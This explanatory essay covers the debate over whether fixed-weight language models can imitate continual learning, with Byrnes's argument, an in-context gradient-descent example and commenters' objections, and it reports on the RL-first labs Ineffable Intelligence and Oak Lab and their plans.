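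1. Real continual learning installs new concepts and skills, each building on earlier ones. In a neural network, this involves many successive changes to the weights.
2. After imitation training ends, the transformer's weights are fixed.
3. To imitate the Q-network's further learning, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those weight changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text.
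4. A practical transformer can't simulate a large, different learning algorithm over millions of steps in this way. Training will find only the closest imitation that a fixed transformer can produce.
5. The practical way to find out what the algorithm would learn is to run it and change real weights. In that case the algorithm does the learning, and imitation doesn't.

Byrnes concludes that language models can imitate a person called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that the training data covers. In his view, they can't imitate the process that changed Joe, at least not well enough to continue it for years in a field that doesn't yet exist. He says this doesn't imply that language models are unintelligent, or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

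The disputed premise is the fourth, because activations can carry out some learning. Suppose a model predicts y = w × x, starts with w = 0 and sees the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.2, sets w to 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so for x = 3 the model predicts 6. A simplified version of attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier positions, can get the same answer without changing any weights. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x and its y, adds the results and scales the sum by 0.2: 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6.

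Byrnes accepts this and cites von Oswald and colleagues (2022) on how in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates. If each layer imitates one update, a 100-layer network imitates 100 in a single pass, far fewer than a million.

A commenter on his post objected that the model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. It can write out intermediate results and use them later. With 100 layers and 10,000 written tokens, information can pass through a million layers in sequence. But each time the information returns to the first layer, it has to go through a token, which carries at most about 17 bits.

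Byrnes answers by imagining a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. He predicts that it couldn't solve difficult problems that go beyond the book. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to rebuild all of this understanding on every pass from the same fixed weights. Its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbook. A student's brain would change as she read the same book, and after a few weeks she would understand it.

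The commenter thought that RL could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to notice when an explanation had failed. Byrnes notes that nobody has run the experiment and offers indirect evidence instead. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which they would have less reason to do if models could learn whole subjects from the prompt. He also cites reports that models get confused by unusual private software and fall back on familiar concepts in very original research.

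OpenAI's mathematical results don't settle this disagreement. A proof of an old conjecture may combine known ideas in an unexpected way, whereas Byrnes is asking for new concepts that a model can keep building on. Mathematicians reportedly can't follow some of the proofs, so it's harder to tell whether the model has combined known ideas or developed new concepts.

The fourth premise, even if true, is about fixed weights rather than imitation. One participant in the discussion restated the conclusion as a claim that transformers can't learn continually at runtime, whatever they trained on. A network trained by RL from scratch would face the same limit once its developers fixed its weights. AlphaGo Zero, for example, stopped improving when its training stopped. A model that kept training on new text every night would be changing its weights while still learning by imitation. The argument shows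 why fixed weights may be a serious limitation, but not why developers should use reward rather than prediction to set them.

### Memory as a substitute for new weights

Some researchers think fixed weights will be only a minor limitation in practice. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues, fairly confidently, that a long prompt and good stored notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. For example, a coding assistant that records a company's conventions in a file can follow them in its next session without any change to the network. The paper also proposes RL training for using such notes, but describes this as an untested sketch.

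Byrnes would call this keeping information rather than gaining knowledge. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of everything an engineer needs to know about lasers and asking him to design a better laser sensor. The man could look up any fact but wouldn't understand it. The comparison is fair for a new science but much less so for most jobs, because a language model has already been trained on nearly every existing subject. An assistant joining a company mostly needs to learn names, preferences and local rules, and it can understand notes about those.

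Updating the weights is also becoming easier. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that a model loses what it learned in context when the conversation ends, but that recent research suggests a weight-based solution may be closer than people assume. One of Byrnes's commenters points to a method that the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for the language model, without a separate training run. Byrnes doesn't think this is real continual learning, because it adds a document's content but doesn't let the system build one new idea on another indefinitely.

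### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have both left larger organisations to build the systems they describe. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (2026). The company had no established commercial product at the time, as Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) notes.

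Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." An agent is to discover everything from motor skills to science through its own actions "in a world built to teach it" (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it added six "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

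The plan is the most direct test of the RL-first view since OpenAI's Universe, and it has far more money. Its hardest problem is probably building a simulated world for the agent to learn in. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, but nobody can write down the rules of chemistry laboratories or human conversation as precisely. Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is a reason to doubt that any simulator could be rich enough, so the two companies' founders may disagree more than their shared opposition to imitation suggests.

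Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. Both came from Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. Sutton said they left to take "a slightly different path" that involves rethinking deep learning entirely, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s*. They want algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. Most current methods go over stored examples many times, which protects old skills but makes it harder to learn from each moment.

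Oak Lab hopes to one day create an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026). That is roughly the power a human brain uses. A single Nvidia H100, a common chip for training language models, can draw 700 watts.

Oak Lab can build on continual backpropagation, an algorithm that Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta published in *Nature* in 2024. They showed that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, and that regularly resetting a few little-used units preserves it. In the podcast, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. But the experiment tested whether networks can keep learning new tasks, which they can do while still forgetting old ones, so his claim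 about forgetting needs separate evidence.

As of mid-October 2026, neither company appears to have published experimental results from the kind of agent it was founded to build. Both are less than a year old, not counting a few months when Ineffable existed mainly on paper, so this isn't evidence that they will fail. An early result to look for would be an agent that starts without human data and learns several unrelated skills one after another without forgetting earlier ones.
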